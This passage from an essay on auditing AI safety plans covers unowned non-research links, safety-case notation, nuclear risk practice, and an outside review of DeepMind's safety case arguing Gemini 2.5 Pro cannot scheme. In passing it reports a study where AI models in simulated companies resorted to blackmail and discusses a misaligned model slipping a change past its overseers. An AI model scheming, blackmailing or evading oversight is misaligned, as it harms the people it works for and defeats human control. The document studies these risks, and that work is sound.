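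|---|---|---|
| Nobody is responsible | No organisation maintains a shared library of safeguards that any AI company could install | Persuading or paying someone to take the job |
| Someone is responsible but inactive | A board committee can block a release but has never met | A deadline, public pressure or a new owner |
| Someone is active but their work is insufficient | Perhaps five people in France meet policymakers and journalists about AI risk | More staff, money or authority |

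The board committee is invented, and the other two examples come from *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. The missing library would include constitutional classifiers, filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material. The author says there was still no ready-to-use version more than a year after the paper on them appeared, and suspects that a small team at each company is therefore repeating the same work. One organisation that agreed to maintain the library might solve this, but more research on classifiers wouldn't.

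A link is an unowned gap only if nobody is responsible for it. The other two kinds of link have owners, and the auditor should name them and say what they have done. The auditor can't tell without asking which of the three rows the single talk from 2023 belongs in, because the speaker may never have accepted responsibility, may have accepted it and stopped, or may still be trying with too little time.

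Marking a link as owned can also do harm, because funders may then treat a second group as a duplicate. The author complains that this happens in AI governance, and argues that policymakers are usually convinced by hearing the same message from several independent people. Delaney and colleagues wanted funders to avoid paying twice for the same research, which is good advice for a proof or a piece of software. But when a link depends on persuasion, an audit should report how much work the owner does and how much the link seems to need.

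### Is political will the main constraint?

The post's main argument is also the best reason to include unowned gaps in an audit. The author believes that companies and governments already know enough to reduce much of the risk from AI but aren't acting on that knowledge. If that is right, a research-only audit could find an active program for every research link while the plan's largest needs went unmet.

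SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, gave its highest overall score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every good practice found at any of its competitors would have scored 59%. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, once expected solving misalignment to require deep new insights. He now thinks about 40 measures, none of which seem very hard, would remove much of the problem, but he has become much more pessimistic about how many of these measures companies have the time or appetite to carry out.

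Government policy on synthetic DNA is another example. Experts have long recommended that companies selling it screen their orders, so that nobody can buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus. The American government's AI plan mentioned the idea, but the author reports that no country had made screening compulsory by mid-2026.

The author blames low awareness among policymakers and a shortage of people trying to raise it. The post cites a 2025 count of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in American AI governance, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. The post's opening applies this ratio to American AI safety in general, but the count covered only governance. The author would prefer at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many advocates.

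The count comes from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that had itself failed to get funding, and readers should allow for that as well as for the author's own stake in advocacy. The ratio alone can't show that the field has too few advocates, because some plans may need many researchers and only a few people to present their results. An auditor would have to know how much advocacy each link needs, and the author calls the preferred ratio a rough estimate.

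The evidence on unused practices is stronger but also limited. If the best company copied all its competitors' good practices, its rating would rise by 24 points, but 41 points would still be missing. Some of those points may depend on known measures that no company has adopted, and others on methods that nobody has developed. The ratings, which the author dates to 2024, may also be out of date.

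One commenter on the post doubted that today's best practices would be enough. Another pointed out that AI systems that keep learning after release could make many current tests useless, and the author agreed that this would probably happen to a good part of them. The author wants research to keep looking for such problems, but replied that companies would learn when their methods had stopped working if they reported incidents and let outsiders test their models. The author expects that most companies won't do this voluntarily, and concludes that researchers need a law to get the data they lack.

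Research also turns general demands on institutions into specific ones. A campaign could persuade a parliament that dangerous models need a licence, but officials would then have to decide which tests a model must pass, what score counts as a failure and how to stop companies from gaming the result. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024) argues that targeted technical research is urgently needed to carry out current regulatory proposals. Badly designed rules on registration, disclosure or approval before sale could burden researchers without making products safe. They could also favour large companies, which can more easily afford to comply.

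The author largely accepts this and lists research that would help, such as work on what the EU's AI Office should demand of companies. Research can also persuade people directly. The author now uses a study of "agentic misalignment" in every presentation to policymakers. In the study, AI models in simulated companies resorted to blackmail. The author had thought that the field had enough demonstrations.

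The disagreement is therefore mostly about where the next person or dollar should go, and the answer can differ from link to link. An auditor can split "the law requires developers to hold back models that fail" into two links. The research link is that someone has specified a usable test, and the non-research link is that a legislature has passed the law and a regulator enforces it. If the test exists and nobody is working on the law, the post's argument applies fully. If advocates are working on the law but nobody has designed the test, a larger campaign could produce a rule that officials can't apply.

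### What equal flags do to priorities

A flag does not record how much a link matters to the plan. If nobody has accepted responsibility for any of Plan 1's three non-research links, all three get the same flag, although they affect the plan's 0.10 chance of success very differently.

| Link in Plan 1 | Current probability | Plan's chance of success if the link were certain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
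| The weights stay secure | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| The developer holds back a failing model | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| There is enough time | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A funder who saw only the flags might start with security because it is the most familiar of the three problems. Even if that work succeeded completely, it would add only a quarter of what the developer link or the time link could add.

The auditor can estimate roughly how much each flagged gap matters without knowing the plan's overall chance of success. If the links are independent, making a link of probability *p* certain multiplies the plan's chance by 1/*p*. That raises the chance by a quarter for a link at 0.8, doubles it for a link at 0.5, and multiplies it by ten for a link at 0.1. Even rating each link as "likely to hold anyway", "could go either way" or "likely to fail" would give funders most of this information. Auditors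 can't say which gap matters most without some estimate, though those who use flags to avoid estimating probabilities may dislike making one.

These gains are upper limits, because hardly any project could make a link certain. They also leave out cost. If better security were very cheap and a new law very expensive, the funder might still do better to start with security.

Counting flags is no better than treating them as equal. Plan 1 has four flags, one for a research link without an active program and three for non-research links that nobody owns. Plan 2 has two research links without active programs and two non-research links. If nobody owns those two either, Plan 2 also has four flags, but its chance of success is 0.18, nearly twice that of Plan 1. An auditor could also change the count by splitting one link into two, even though nothing in the world would be different.

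A gap can matter more in one plan than in another. Making the weights completely secure would add 0.025 to Plan 1 and 0.045 to Plan 2, because the rest of Plan 2 is more likely to succeed. The auditor should therefore size each flag for each plan.

A flag can also attract the wrong kind of help. A research funder who reads "weight security: no owner" may pay for a paper on weight security, because research is what they know how to fund. In the two invented plans, the paper would add almost nothing because suitable defences already exist, and the developer needs engineers to install them and a budget to maintain them. The expert survey on security research could encourage this mistake, because its importance ratings were based on the assumption that implementation would happen.

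Funders have other reasons to prefer research. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* acknowledges that a research grant may at worst waste effort, while advocacy can backfire by making AI a partisan issue or locking in a bad law. The author replies that AI policy is already partisan and existing regulation already flawed. This weakens the objection, but a clumsy campaign could still make both problems worse.

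The auditor can reduce the risk of a mismatch by stating in each flag what is missing. For Plan 1, the security entry might read "staff and money to install existing defences", and the developer entry "a board rule or law that gives someone the power to block a release". A funder who can't pay for either would then know to look elsewhere in the audit, or to pass the entry to someone who can.

### How safety cases mark an undeveloped claim

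Many engineers who write safety cases draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which already has a symbol for a missing piece of argument. GSN began at the University of York in the early 1990s, and its current rules are in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Rectangles contain claims, circles refer to evidence, and arrows connect each claim to its support. A hollow diamond under a rectangle marks a claim that the writer has intentionally left undeveloped.

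One of the standard's examples argues that a factory press's drive machinery won't trap an operator's hands. It claims that a safety cage surrounds the machinery and that the press stops safely if anyone tampers with the cage. An inspection report supports the first claim, but the second needs more explanation. If the writer put a diamond under the second claim, readers would know that the argument was unfinished. The inspection report alone couldn't establish that operators' hands are safe, because that conclusion needs both claims.

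GSN draws an assumption as an oval marked with the letter A and defines it as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". If "the press stops safely" were an assumption, the safety case could support the conclusion that operators' hands are safe provided that the press stops. Because the statement is marked with a diamond instead, the case can't yet support a conclusion about their hands.

In both versions, nobody has shown that the press stops. The writer could redraw the rectangle as an oval in a few seconds, and the safety case would look finished without any change to the press. The same could happen to the claim "the developer will hold back a model that fails its tests". A reviewer who compares two versions of a safety case should therefore check whether any undeveloped claims have become assumptions and ask what justified the change.

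An assumption is the right symbol if readers can judge for themselves whether the statement is true, or if somebody else has agreed to check it. An undeveloped claim, marked with a diamond, is better if the argument needs evidence that someone still has to produce. For an unowned gap, the diamond is usually more accurate, because nobody has agreed to produce the evidence or to make the statement true.

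The diamond doesn't show why the work is missing or who should do it. An auditor who borrows the notation has to add the result of the ownership check, the date and the possible owners. Without these details, the diamond looks the same whether an engineer will finish the claim next week or finishing it would require a treaty.

If the evidence never arrives, SCSC also advises writers to search for more and, if they find none, to rewrite the claim to fit the evidence they have. They must then revise every higher-level claim that depended on it. A company with good tests but nobody responsible for acting on the results might have to replace "we will not release a dangerous model" with "our tests will detect a dangerous model". This much weaker claim can't support a decision to release the model to the public.

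### Open hazards in the Nimrod safety case

A safety case that relies on future conduct may always have an undeveloped claim. Readers who see that claim in every version may stop noticing it. The people responsible may also mark it as resolved without resolving it, because they want a finished document. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, shows what can happen as a result.

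On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and wrote its report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he attributed the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

The aircraft already had a safety case, which was supposed to identify dangers of this kind. It was prepared from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave concluded that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers.

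BAE Systems, which drew up most of the safety case, also left much of the work unfinished, with 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the Review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. These labels were more honest than claiming the hazards were under control, but they protected nobody, because the aircraft kept flying with the hazards still present.

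The Review also describes how the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft dealt with the most important hazard, the outstanding fire risk from the hot pipe. The team classified it as "tolerable", but Haddon-Cave judged that it plainly wasn't. The classification was worse than leaving the question open, because it reassured people and gave nobody a reason to look at the risk again.

Haddon-Cave blamed a general belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork and had little reason to worry about its open hazards. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* repeats the Review's warning that, on the day before the shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, an analysis of past incidents alone could have suggested that it was safe. An AI company that has released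 several models without a disaster could make the same mistake about an open claim in its safety case.

The Nimrod case shows that a label is of little use unless somebody has to act on it. It can't show that open hazards alone lead to accidents, because the Nimrod had many other problems. For each undeveloped claim, an AI safety case could state who must supply the evidence, by what date, and what the company may not do until then. For example, if nobody owned the decision to hold back a failing model, the company could keep the model in a closed test environment until a board committee accepted that responsibility in writing.

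## Leaving the link out of scope

An auditor can also decide not to examine a non-research link. A team of machine learning researchers, for example, may have nothing useful to add about a company's board. But readers may assume that an omitted link doesn't matter.

### How to exclude a link openly

The four steps here are a proposal, although nuclear regulators ask for something similar.

The auditor first specifies which link is out of scope. For Plan 1, the entry could be "this audit does not examine whether the developer holds back a model that fails its tests". This is better than "governance is out of scope", which could cover anything from a treaty to a technician's checklist.

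The auditor then gives the reason for leaving the link out. Lack of expertise, lack of access, and evidence that the link can't affect the question at hand are good reasons. Difficulty alone is a poor one, because the links that are hardest to score may also be the most likely to fail.

The third step is to say who examines the link instead. The examiner need not be the owner, since an examiner only checks whether the link holds. The auditor should confirm that the examiner covers the link. For example, the outside auditors promised in the White House accord may never look at this link, because the accord doesn't cover withholding a model. If nobody examines the link, the auditor should state that in the entry.

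Finally, the auditor checks whether each conclusion would still be true whether the excluded links hold or fail. Plan 1's chance of success would be 0.5 if its three non-research links were certain to hold, and zero if any of them were certain to fail. An auditor who excludes those links can therefore conclude only that the chance is between 0 and 0.5, a range too wide to be much use. The auditor can still rank two Plan 1 projects that need the same amount of time, as with conditional scores, and should keep that ranking but drop any claim about the plan's success.

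### How nuclear regulators handle what is missing

An American nuclear plant operator that wants to change something can support its request to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with a probabilistic risk assessment. This is a model of how equipment failures and human errors could combine to damage the reactor's core, and how often that would happen. No such model includes everything. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains what the NRC expects operators to do about whatever the model leaves out.

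They call the resulting doubt "completeness uncertainty". Analysts may leave out a danger because nobody has thought of it, because they consider it negligible, or because they lack the money or an agreed method to model it. One of their examples is an organisation's effect on risk, which these assessments typically leave out. So even a field with decades of experience in calculating risk tends to omit something very similar to the non-research links in an AI safety plan.

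An operator whose model lacks something relevant has three options. It can extend the model. It can change its request so that the missing part no longer matters. For example, if the model doesn't cover fires, the operator can leave alone any equipment that would help in a fire. Or it can show that the missing part is too small to affect the decision, which engineers call screening.

Screening is sometimes easy. An avalanche, for example, can't hit a plant in the middle of a desert. In harder cases the operator can use a bounding analysis, which combines the worst credible outcome with the highest credible frequency. For a fire, this might mean assuming that every fire in a room destroys all the equipment there and that nobody puts it out. If even this assumption hardly raises the total risk, the operator can leave the fire out of the detailed model. For human error, Drouin and colleagues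 say that a bounding estimate requires setting the error probability to 1.

The equivalent for a safety plan is to assume that people don't do what the plan needs. Plan 1 fails on that assumption, so an auditor can't screen out any of its three non-research links. The same is true of any link that a plan needs. The auditor can still exclude such a link, but then has to claim less, as the operator who changed the request did.

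Drouin and colleagues also limit the total that an operator may screen out. Each accident sequence left out should account for less than 1% of the core damage frequency from its type of hazard, and all of them together for less than 5%. Without the second limit, an analyst could divide a serious accident into many minor variants and dismiss them one at a time. An AI auditor could make the same mistake with ten independent links that each have a 0.95 chance of holding. Each link may look safe to ignore, but the chance that all ten hold is 0.60.

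The operator has to explain anything it leaves out of its model, and the explanation has to be more convincing when the estimated risk is close to the acceptable limit. If the explanation is insufficient, NRC staff will probably reject the request as a risk-informed application. No regulator checks a coverage audit this way, so the funder who commissions one would have to ask for the explanation. Screening also can't deal with dangers nobody has recognised, so the NRC relies on other protections for those, such as safety margins.

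Nuclear practice offers a precedent for leaving out security. The American Nuclear Society's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) explicitly excludes only deliberate attacks, such as sabotage and terrorism, from the hazards it covers. But American plants also have to follow separate security rules, and the NRC tests their guards with mock attacks. An auditor who cites this precedent for leaving out the theft of model weights should be able to name someone who tests the developer's defences.

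### The case for a narrow scope

The best example of what a narrow scope can achieve is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). It followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, where more than 100 people from 13 countries discussed priorities for AI safety research. Contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and from government safety institutes and universities. Casper and Mindermann set out the areas of broad agreement. They cover only technical research, exclude AI policy research and stress that the result is "not a policy document".

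The narrow scope probably made agreement easier. Researchers at Huawei and OpenAI can both want a better test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, even if their governments disagree about who may buy advanced chips. This is an inference. Casper and Mindermann don't give it as their reason, but they do argue that competitors often share an interest in safety research, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety.

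The scope may also have kept the contributors to subjects they knew well. I find this less convincing, because several of them work for policy organisations, including IAPS. The group could probably have written about policy, but would have had more trouble agreeing on it.

The exclusion only partly meets the four steps above. The scope statement names the excluded field but gives no reason for the exclusion and doesn't say who should set priorities for policy research instead. Casper and Mindermann do much better on the last step, limiting the conclusions, because they make clear that their list of research priorities isn't a complete safety plan. They say in the summary that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods alone won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt good practices and face consequences when they don't.

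Their discussion of child safety shows why the warning matters. They consider the science of preventing AI-generated abuse images comparatively mature. The main constraints they name are standardisation, adoption and safeguards that people can't easily remove. Durable safeguards still need research, but adoption depends on companies. An audit limited to research could find active programs on filtering training data and detecting abusive images, and report good coverage, even if some companies used neither method.

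The scope has also changed since the first edition in 2025, which covered risk assessment, development and control. Casper and Mindermann have added societal resilience as a fourth area, because growing misuse and malfunctions have shown that prevention isn't enough. The new section covers monitoring how AI spreads through society, responding to incidents, and infrastructure for AI agents.

It is still a research agenda, though some items are close to the boundary. Researchers can develop tools that repair software faster, but a hospital is protected only after its staff install the repair. Another priority, screening orders for synthetic DNA, depends on the companies that sell DNA as well as on research. An auditor who excludes "policy" should therefore check each link, because a priority that looks technical may contain a delivery link that nobody has examined. The auditor should also state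 what would prompt a review of the exclusion, as for an assumption, since a year of incidents was enough to change the emphasis in Singapore.

### What coverage percentages hide

Auditors who exclude non-research links often summarise the rest as a percentage. For the two invented plans, that percentage depends heavily on how the auditor treats the excluded links.

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
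| Coverage if non-research links are excluded | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Coverage if non-research links count as uncovered | 3 of 7 (43%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Chance of success | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Plan 1 has the better coverage on either count, but Plan 2 is nearly twice as likely to succeed. Coverage records whether somebody is working on a link, and that work may fail. It also treats links as if strength in one could make up for weakness in another. But a plan that needs all seven of its links will fail if one is hopeless, however many programs are working on the other six.

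If a funder starts a program for Plan 1's one neglected research link, an auditor who excludes non-research links could accurately report 100% coverage, but that figure would be very misleading. Even if all four research links were then certain to succeed, Plan 1 would have only a 0.2 chance of success, the probability that its three non-research links all hold.

The lower percentages aren't estimates of success either. They treat secure weights as uncovered, although the weights have a 0.8 chance of staying secure. They also cap Plan 1's coverage at 4 in 7, or 57%, however much research anyone funds. It would be clearer to report the two groups separately, as in "three of four research links have an active program, and this audit did not examine three non-research links". The research figure can still help track one plan over several years, as long as the auditor keeps the same list of links.

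Excluding a link affects the choice of projects in the same way as assuming that it holds, because leaving a number out of a multiplication gives the same answer as setting it to 1. The audit therefore wrongly favours the Plan 1 project over the Plan 2 project, just as the conditional scores did.

A conditional score comes with stated premises, which readers can dispute. If the auditor leaves the link out, readers have no premise to question, and a funder may not realise that Plan 1 needs the developer's cooperation.

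The auditor can correct this without estimating any excluded link. The Plan 1 project adds twice as much to its plan's research part as the Plan 2 project does, so it is the better choice only if Plan 1's non-research links are more than half as likely to hold as Plan 2's. The auditor can print that condition next to the ranking. A funder without probability estimates might still notice that Plan 1 needs a delay of several years and Plan 2 doesn't, and decide the condition is unlikely to be met.

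### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

Scope causes a different problem in a safety case, where the main claim can be broader than the argument that supports it. In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and an awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and the company's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short.

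*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people from outside the company, with backgrounds in safety engineering, machine learning, AI testing and governance. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the safety case separately and listed their concerns. They then used the Assurance 2.0 framework to check its scope and logic, worked out how the model could cause harm and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original doesn't justify using the model. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end.

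The reviewers praised DeepMind for presenting its argument clearly, designing thoughtful tests and releasing them for others to use. They also found it more open than most developers about how much the case depended on those tests and what might prove it wrong. DeepMind claimed only that the model was unable to scheme successfully, so it avoided the harder task of showing that the model's goals were good.

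But the reviewers couldn't tell exactly what the safety case covered. Its main claim was very broad, while DeepMind seemed to intend only harm from a misaligned model. It was unclear whether the claim included honest mistakes by the model, or a person misusing a model that was also scheming. If a company writes one safety case about misuse and another about misalignment, and each excludes the other's subject, neither will cover that combination.

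DeepMind also hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold of a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills 100 to 1,000 people or causes thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" was equally vague. It might mean a few research teams at DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. A model that can edit Android's code could do far more damage than one that summarises research papers.

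The safety case also didn't state how long it would remain valid. The reviewers considered this a fundamental problem because developers are trying to give models some of the abilities that would undermine the argument. For example, a model that understands its situation better is also a more useful product. DeepMind could have addressed this by stating which test results would invalidate the case.

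A version with an explicit scope might read, "Gemini 2.5 Pro, used by these teams with these tools, cannot cause more than $1 billion of damage by scheming, and this claim lapses if a later test shows either of the following abilities". It could then exclude misuse and mistakes and cite where the company examines them. This claim sounds less impressive, but a manager could tell whether it applied to their decision.

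The scope also determines how strong some of the reviewers' objections are. DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm. The reviewers counter with the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. Nobody at CrowdStrike was scheming, so the example doesn't directly refute the safety case if the case is only about scheming. But it does show that one bad change can cause severe harm, and a misaligned model might need much less stealth to get one change past its overseers than to deceive them for months. The reviewers' other main example, the trading firm Knight Capital, is weaker because the firm's loss of more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 is less than half their own financial threshold for severe harm.

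In one counter-case about non-research links, the reviewers of a DeepMind safety case argue that tests of a model can't justify using it unless the company also shows that its procedures and organisation are sound, as aviation, carmaking and other safety-critical industries require. This demand is reasonable for a deployment decision, and the reviewers applied the standards for one. But they acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide anything or had written it only as exploratory research. A research paper can reasonably leave out the company's procedures, provided that nobody later treats it as permission to deploy. The reviewers also say that the gaps they found reflect the state of the whole field, not a failing peculiar to DeepMind.

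### Placing the technical case inside a larger one

Safety engineers at the University of York object to narrow scope more generally. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Hawkins and colleagues complain that safety cases for the most advanced models consider what a model can do but not where people will use it. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded", meaning that the argument should weigh safety against other values such as privacy, connect technical claims to social ones, and follow established safety practice.

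The proposed structure has three levels. The top level is an ethical argument about who benefits from the AI system, who bears the risk and whether the trade-offs are fair. The second is an argument about the whole system, including the people who operate it and the controls around it. The third consists of claims about the AI model itself, which have to support the levels above.

One of their examples shows what a test of the model alone would miss. Under hospital rules, intensive care nurses should have a written prescription before they give a drug through a drip. In an emergency, a doctor may tell a nurse to go ahead and write the prescription later. An AI system that always required an electronic prescription first would follow the rules but could delay urgent treatment. Its designers would discover the problem only by studying how the ward works in practice.

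A wider scope can also make the technical argument easier. On a drone, a separate monitor can block any sudden change of direction that the AI component commands. The engineers then have less to prove about the AI, because the system can tolerate some of its mistakes. An audit or safety case that covers only the model leaves out this protection, so it may sometimes make a system look more dangerous than it is.

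Habli and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow focus can produce stronger and more detailed evidence, and they call the existing work on dangerous capabilities essential. Their alternative is still only a template, whose modules someone must develop for each particular system, and they concede that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into specific requirements. The developer of a general-purpose model also may not know all the places where customers will use it, and can hardly write a detailed system argument for a hospital that hasn't yet bought the model.

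The two approaches are compatible if each specialist writes one part of the argument and somebody is responsible for the whole. DeepMind's researchers could keep their safety case about scheming as a technical module, while the people who run each product describe what access the model has there and who can stop it. The person assembling the argument could then use each module's exclusions to work out what the other modules have to cover. In Plan 1, for example, the researchers who design the tests could leave the board's behaviour out of their module, but the company would need another module showing who will hold back a model that fails.

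## Choosing a treatment for each link and checking the audit

This procedure for choosing among the four treatments combines the arguments for and against them, and is not an established standard. Some parts have precedents outside AI, mainly in British guidance for government analysts and a planning method that RAND developed for the US Army. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) admit that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and suggest judging a method by whether planners find it useful. The same modest test seems right for an audit procedure.

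### The link record

An auditor can apply more than one treatment to the same link. In Plan 1, the auditor could score the research on the assumption that the developer holds back a failing model, put the chance of this between 0.3 and 0.7, and note that nobody has agreed to block the release. These entries don't conflict, because the first records the assumption behind the score, the second how likely it is to hold, and the third who is responsible for it.

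A plain list of conditions loses these distinctions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example safety case for an AI coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The case relies on several things without assuring them, such as the underlying AI model, the internet, the regulatory environment and "the decision-maker". Listing the decision-maker is better than leaving them out, but the entry doesn't specify what they have to do, whether they have agreed to do it, or what happens if they don't.

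A record with eight fields for each link would answer those questions. For the developer link in Plan 1, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | When a model fails an agreed test, someone stops its release and its use inside the company until it passes |
| Plans that need it | Plan 1 |
| Treatment | Probability range, with a flag |
| Owner | None confirmed; a board committee could accept the job |
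| Evidence | OpenAI held back a model in 2026; Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause |
| Range | 0.3 to 0.7, with a central estimate of 0.5 |
| Consequence if false | Plan 1 fails, and its research project adds nothing |
| Review trigger | Each new model, any change in the company's safety policy, and 1 July each year |

The closest precedent is the assumptions log in *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), which guides analysts across the British government. The log should describe each assumption, quantify its effect and reliability, and record who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. Best Practice and Impact's *Assumptions and decision log guide*, a draft template for British analysts, adds a range, a date for the next review and a list of the other assumptions each one depends on. An auditor could put these dependencies under "consequence if false", so that anyone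 who learns a link has failed knows which others to recheck.

Neither log has a field for who has to make the assumption true. An official who signs off the statement "the new road opens in 2030" has only approved the use of that date, and the builders still have to finish the road. The owner field is therefore the main addition to existing practice. An auditor who copied a government template without adding this field might record the person who approved an assumption as its owner.

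The "consequence if false" field comes from RAND's method, in which an assumption is important if its failure would significantly change the plan. Planners imagine a plausible world in which the assumption has failed and work out what they would do there. Dewar and colleagues distinguish shaping actions, which influence whether the assumption holds, from hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. For the developer link, persuading the board to adopt a rule on blocking releases would be a shaping action. Helping hospitals and banks prepare for a model that the company releases despite a failed test would be a hedging action. The auditor can list both, since a funder who can't influence the board may still be able to pay for the preparations.

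Listing every plan that needs a link saves work, because several plans can share one record. It can also expose disagreements about what the link means. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to check that the assumptions in separate safety cases are compatible, and the same check is useful for plans. If Plan 1 needed secure weights until 2032 and Plan 2 needed them for only a year, the plans would need separate statements and probably separate ranges.

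### The order of decisions

The auditor first considers whether to exclude the link. This is safe only if neither the ranking of projects nor the conclusion about safety depends on it. Suppose a safety case allows a 2% risk of serious harm, and the risk would rise from 1% to 1.5% if staff forgot to lock their computers. The case can leave out computer locking, provided the risk stays under 2% when all the other excluded links fail too.

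Secure weights don't pass this test in the invented plans, because both plans fail if a thief copies the weights. The probability that the weights stay secure cancels out of the comparison between the two projects, but the auditor still has to keep the link in any audit that includes a claim about either plan's success.

If the link stays in, the auditor can assume it will hold when an owner has accepted responsibility for it and someone can check it. Plan 2 needs the developer to run the agreed tests. If a testing manager has accepted this job in writing and an outside inspector can see the results, the auditor can reasonably score the research as if the tests will happen. Without an owner, an inspector might discover that nobody ran the tests, but nobody would have been responsible for running them. The manager could also stop testing without anyone outside knowing if nobody could inspect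 the results.

The auditor adds a probability range to a link if the audit compares plans or the link is in doubt. In a comparison, even a link with a reliable owner needs a range, because the ranking of projects from different plans can reverse once the non-research links have probabilities. A link is in doubt if the evidence conflicts, the estimators disagree, or the outcome depends on people whom the developer can't control. Barrett and colleagues tentatively propose the name "contextual doubt" for uncertainty about outside factors that affect safety but the developer can't control. A rival's decision to speed up its work would be one example.

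To set the range, the auditor can follow *The Green Book 2026* (HM Treasury, 2026), the British government's guide to judging spending proposals. It calls for a central estimate and the lowest and highest reasonable values, with the assumptions behind them. It also requires an adjustment for optimism, based on how far past forecasts missed. An auditor estimating the time link should make the same adjustment, since projects usually take longer than their planners expect.

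Finally, the auditor flags the link whenever the ownership check hasn't confirmed an owner, even if the record gives the link a high probability or contains other good news. A link may probably hold only because a company has no reason to break it yet, and someone may need to take responsibility before that changes. For a fact about the world, such as whether AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment, the flag should read "nobody can own this" so that a funder doesn't waste time looking for an owner. Someone could still agree to watch for signs that the fact is false.

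### Replacing an estimate with a threshold

Many people who can't give a precise probability for a link can still judge whether it is above or below a certain level. Doctors have used this idea for uncertain diagnoses. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's model, which finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating a patient are equally good. If treatment gives a sick patient benefit *B* and does a healthy patient harm *H*, that probability is *H*/(*B* + *H*). When the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. A doctor who thinks a patient is 30% to 60% likely to be ill can then prescribe the treatment without narrowing the estimate.

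Government economists use a similar method. HM Treasury wants analysts to calculate at least one "switching value" for their preferred option, which is the point at which the option stops being good value. When analysts can't price a benefit, they can work out how much it would have to be worth for the option to be good value, then explain whether past evidence makes that likely.

For the two invented projects, let *p* be the probability that all of Plan 1's non-research links hold. The equivalent probability for Plan 2 is 0.6, so the Plan 1 project is better only if

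0.10 × *p* > 0.05 × 0.6, which means *p* > 0.30.

The auditor can now ask people whether there is more than a 30% chance that the weights stay secure, the developer holds back failing models and there is enough time. One person might put the chance at 5% and another at 25%, but both would answer no, so the funder would choose Plan 2's project.

Sometimes an estimate for one link is enough to choose between the projects. The chance that several links all hold can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, whether or not they are independent. If everyone agrees that the chance of enough time is below 0.30, Plan 2's project is better and nobody has to estimate the other two links. If the chance that Plan 1's links all hold is above 0.5, its project is better even if Plan 2's links are certain.

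The threshold depends on the research estimates, so the auditor should test those too. The threshold would rise to about 0.43 if the Plan 1 project added 0.07 instead of 0.10, and fall to 0.20 if it added 0.15. If *p* is estimated at 0.35, the projects rank differently in these two cases, and the auditor should report the ranking as unsettled.

When a funder is only choosing between projects, a wrong choice loses little if *p* is close to the threshold. If *p* were 0.25, a funder who picked Plan 1 by mistake would gain 0.025 instead of 0.03. If *p* were 0.05, the same mistake would reduce the gain to 0.005. Paying for months of forecasting to settle a close ranking is therefore seldom worthwhile.

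An auditor with no numbers can compare the lists of links. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* interprets Barnett and Scher's preference for an international halt this way, as favoring the strategy with the fewest conditions and several ways to succeed. If one plan needed all of another plan's non-research links and some more, its links would be no more likely to all hold than the other plan's. But Plans 1 and 2 share only secure weights, so although Plan 1 has three non-research links and Plan 2 has two, this is only a hint that Plan 2's are more likely to hold.

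A safety case needs a much higher threshold. With the earlier risks of 1% if an assumption holds and 20% if it fails, and a limit of 2%, the overall-risk formula requires the writers' confidence in the assumption to be at least

(20 − 2)/(20 − 1) = 18/19, or about 95%.

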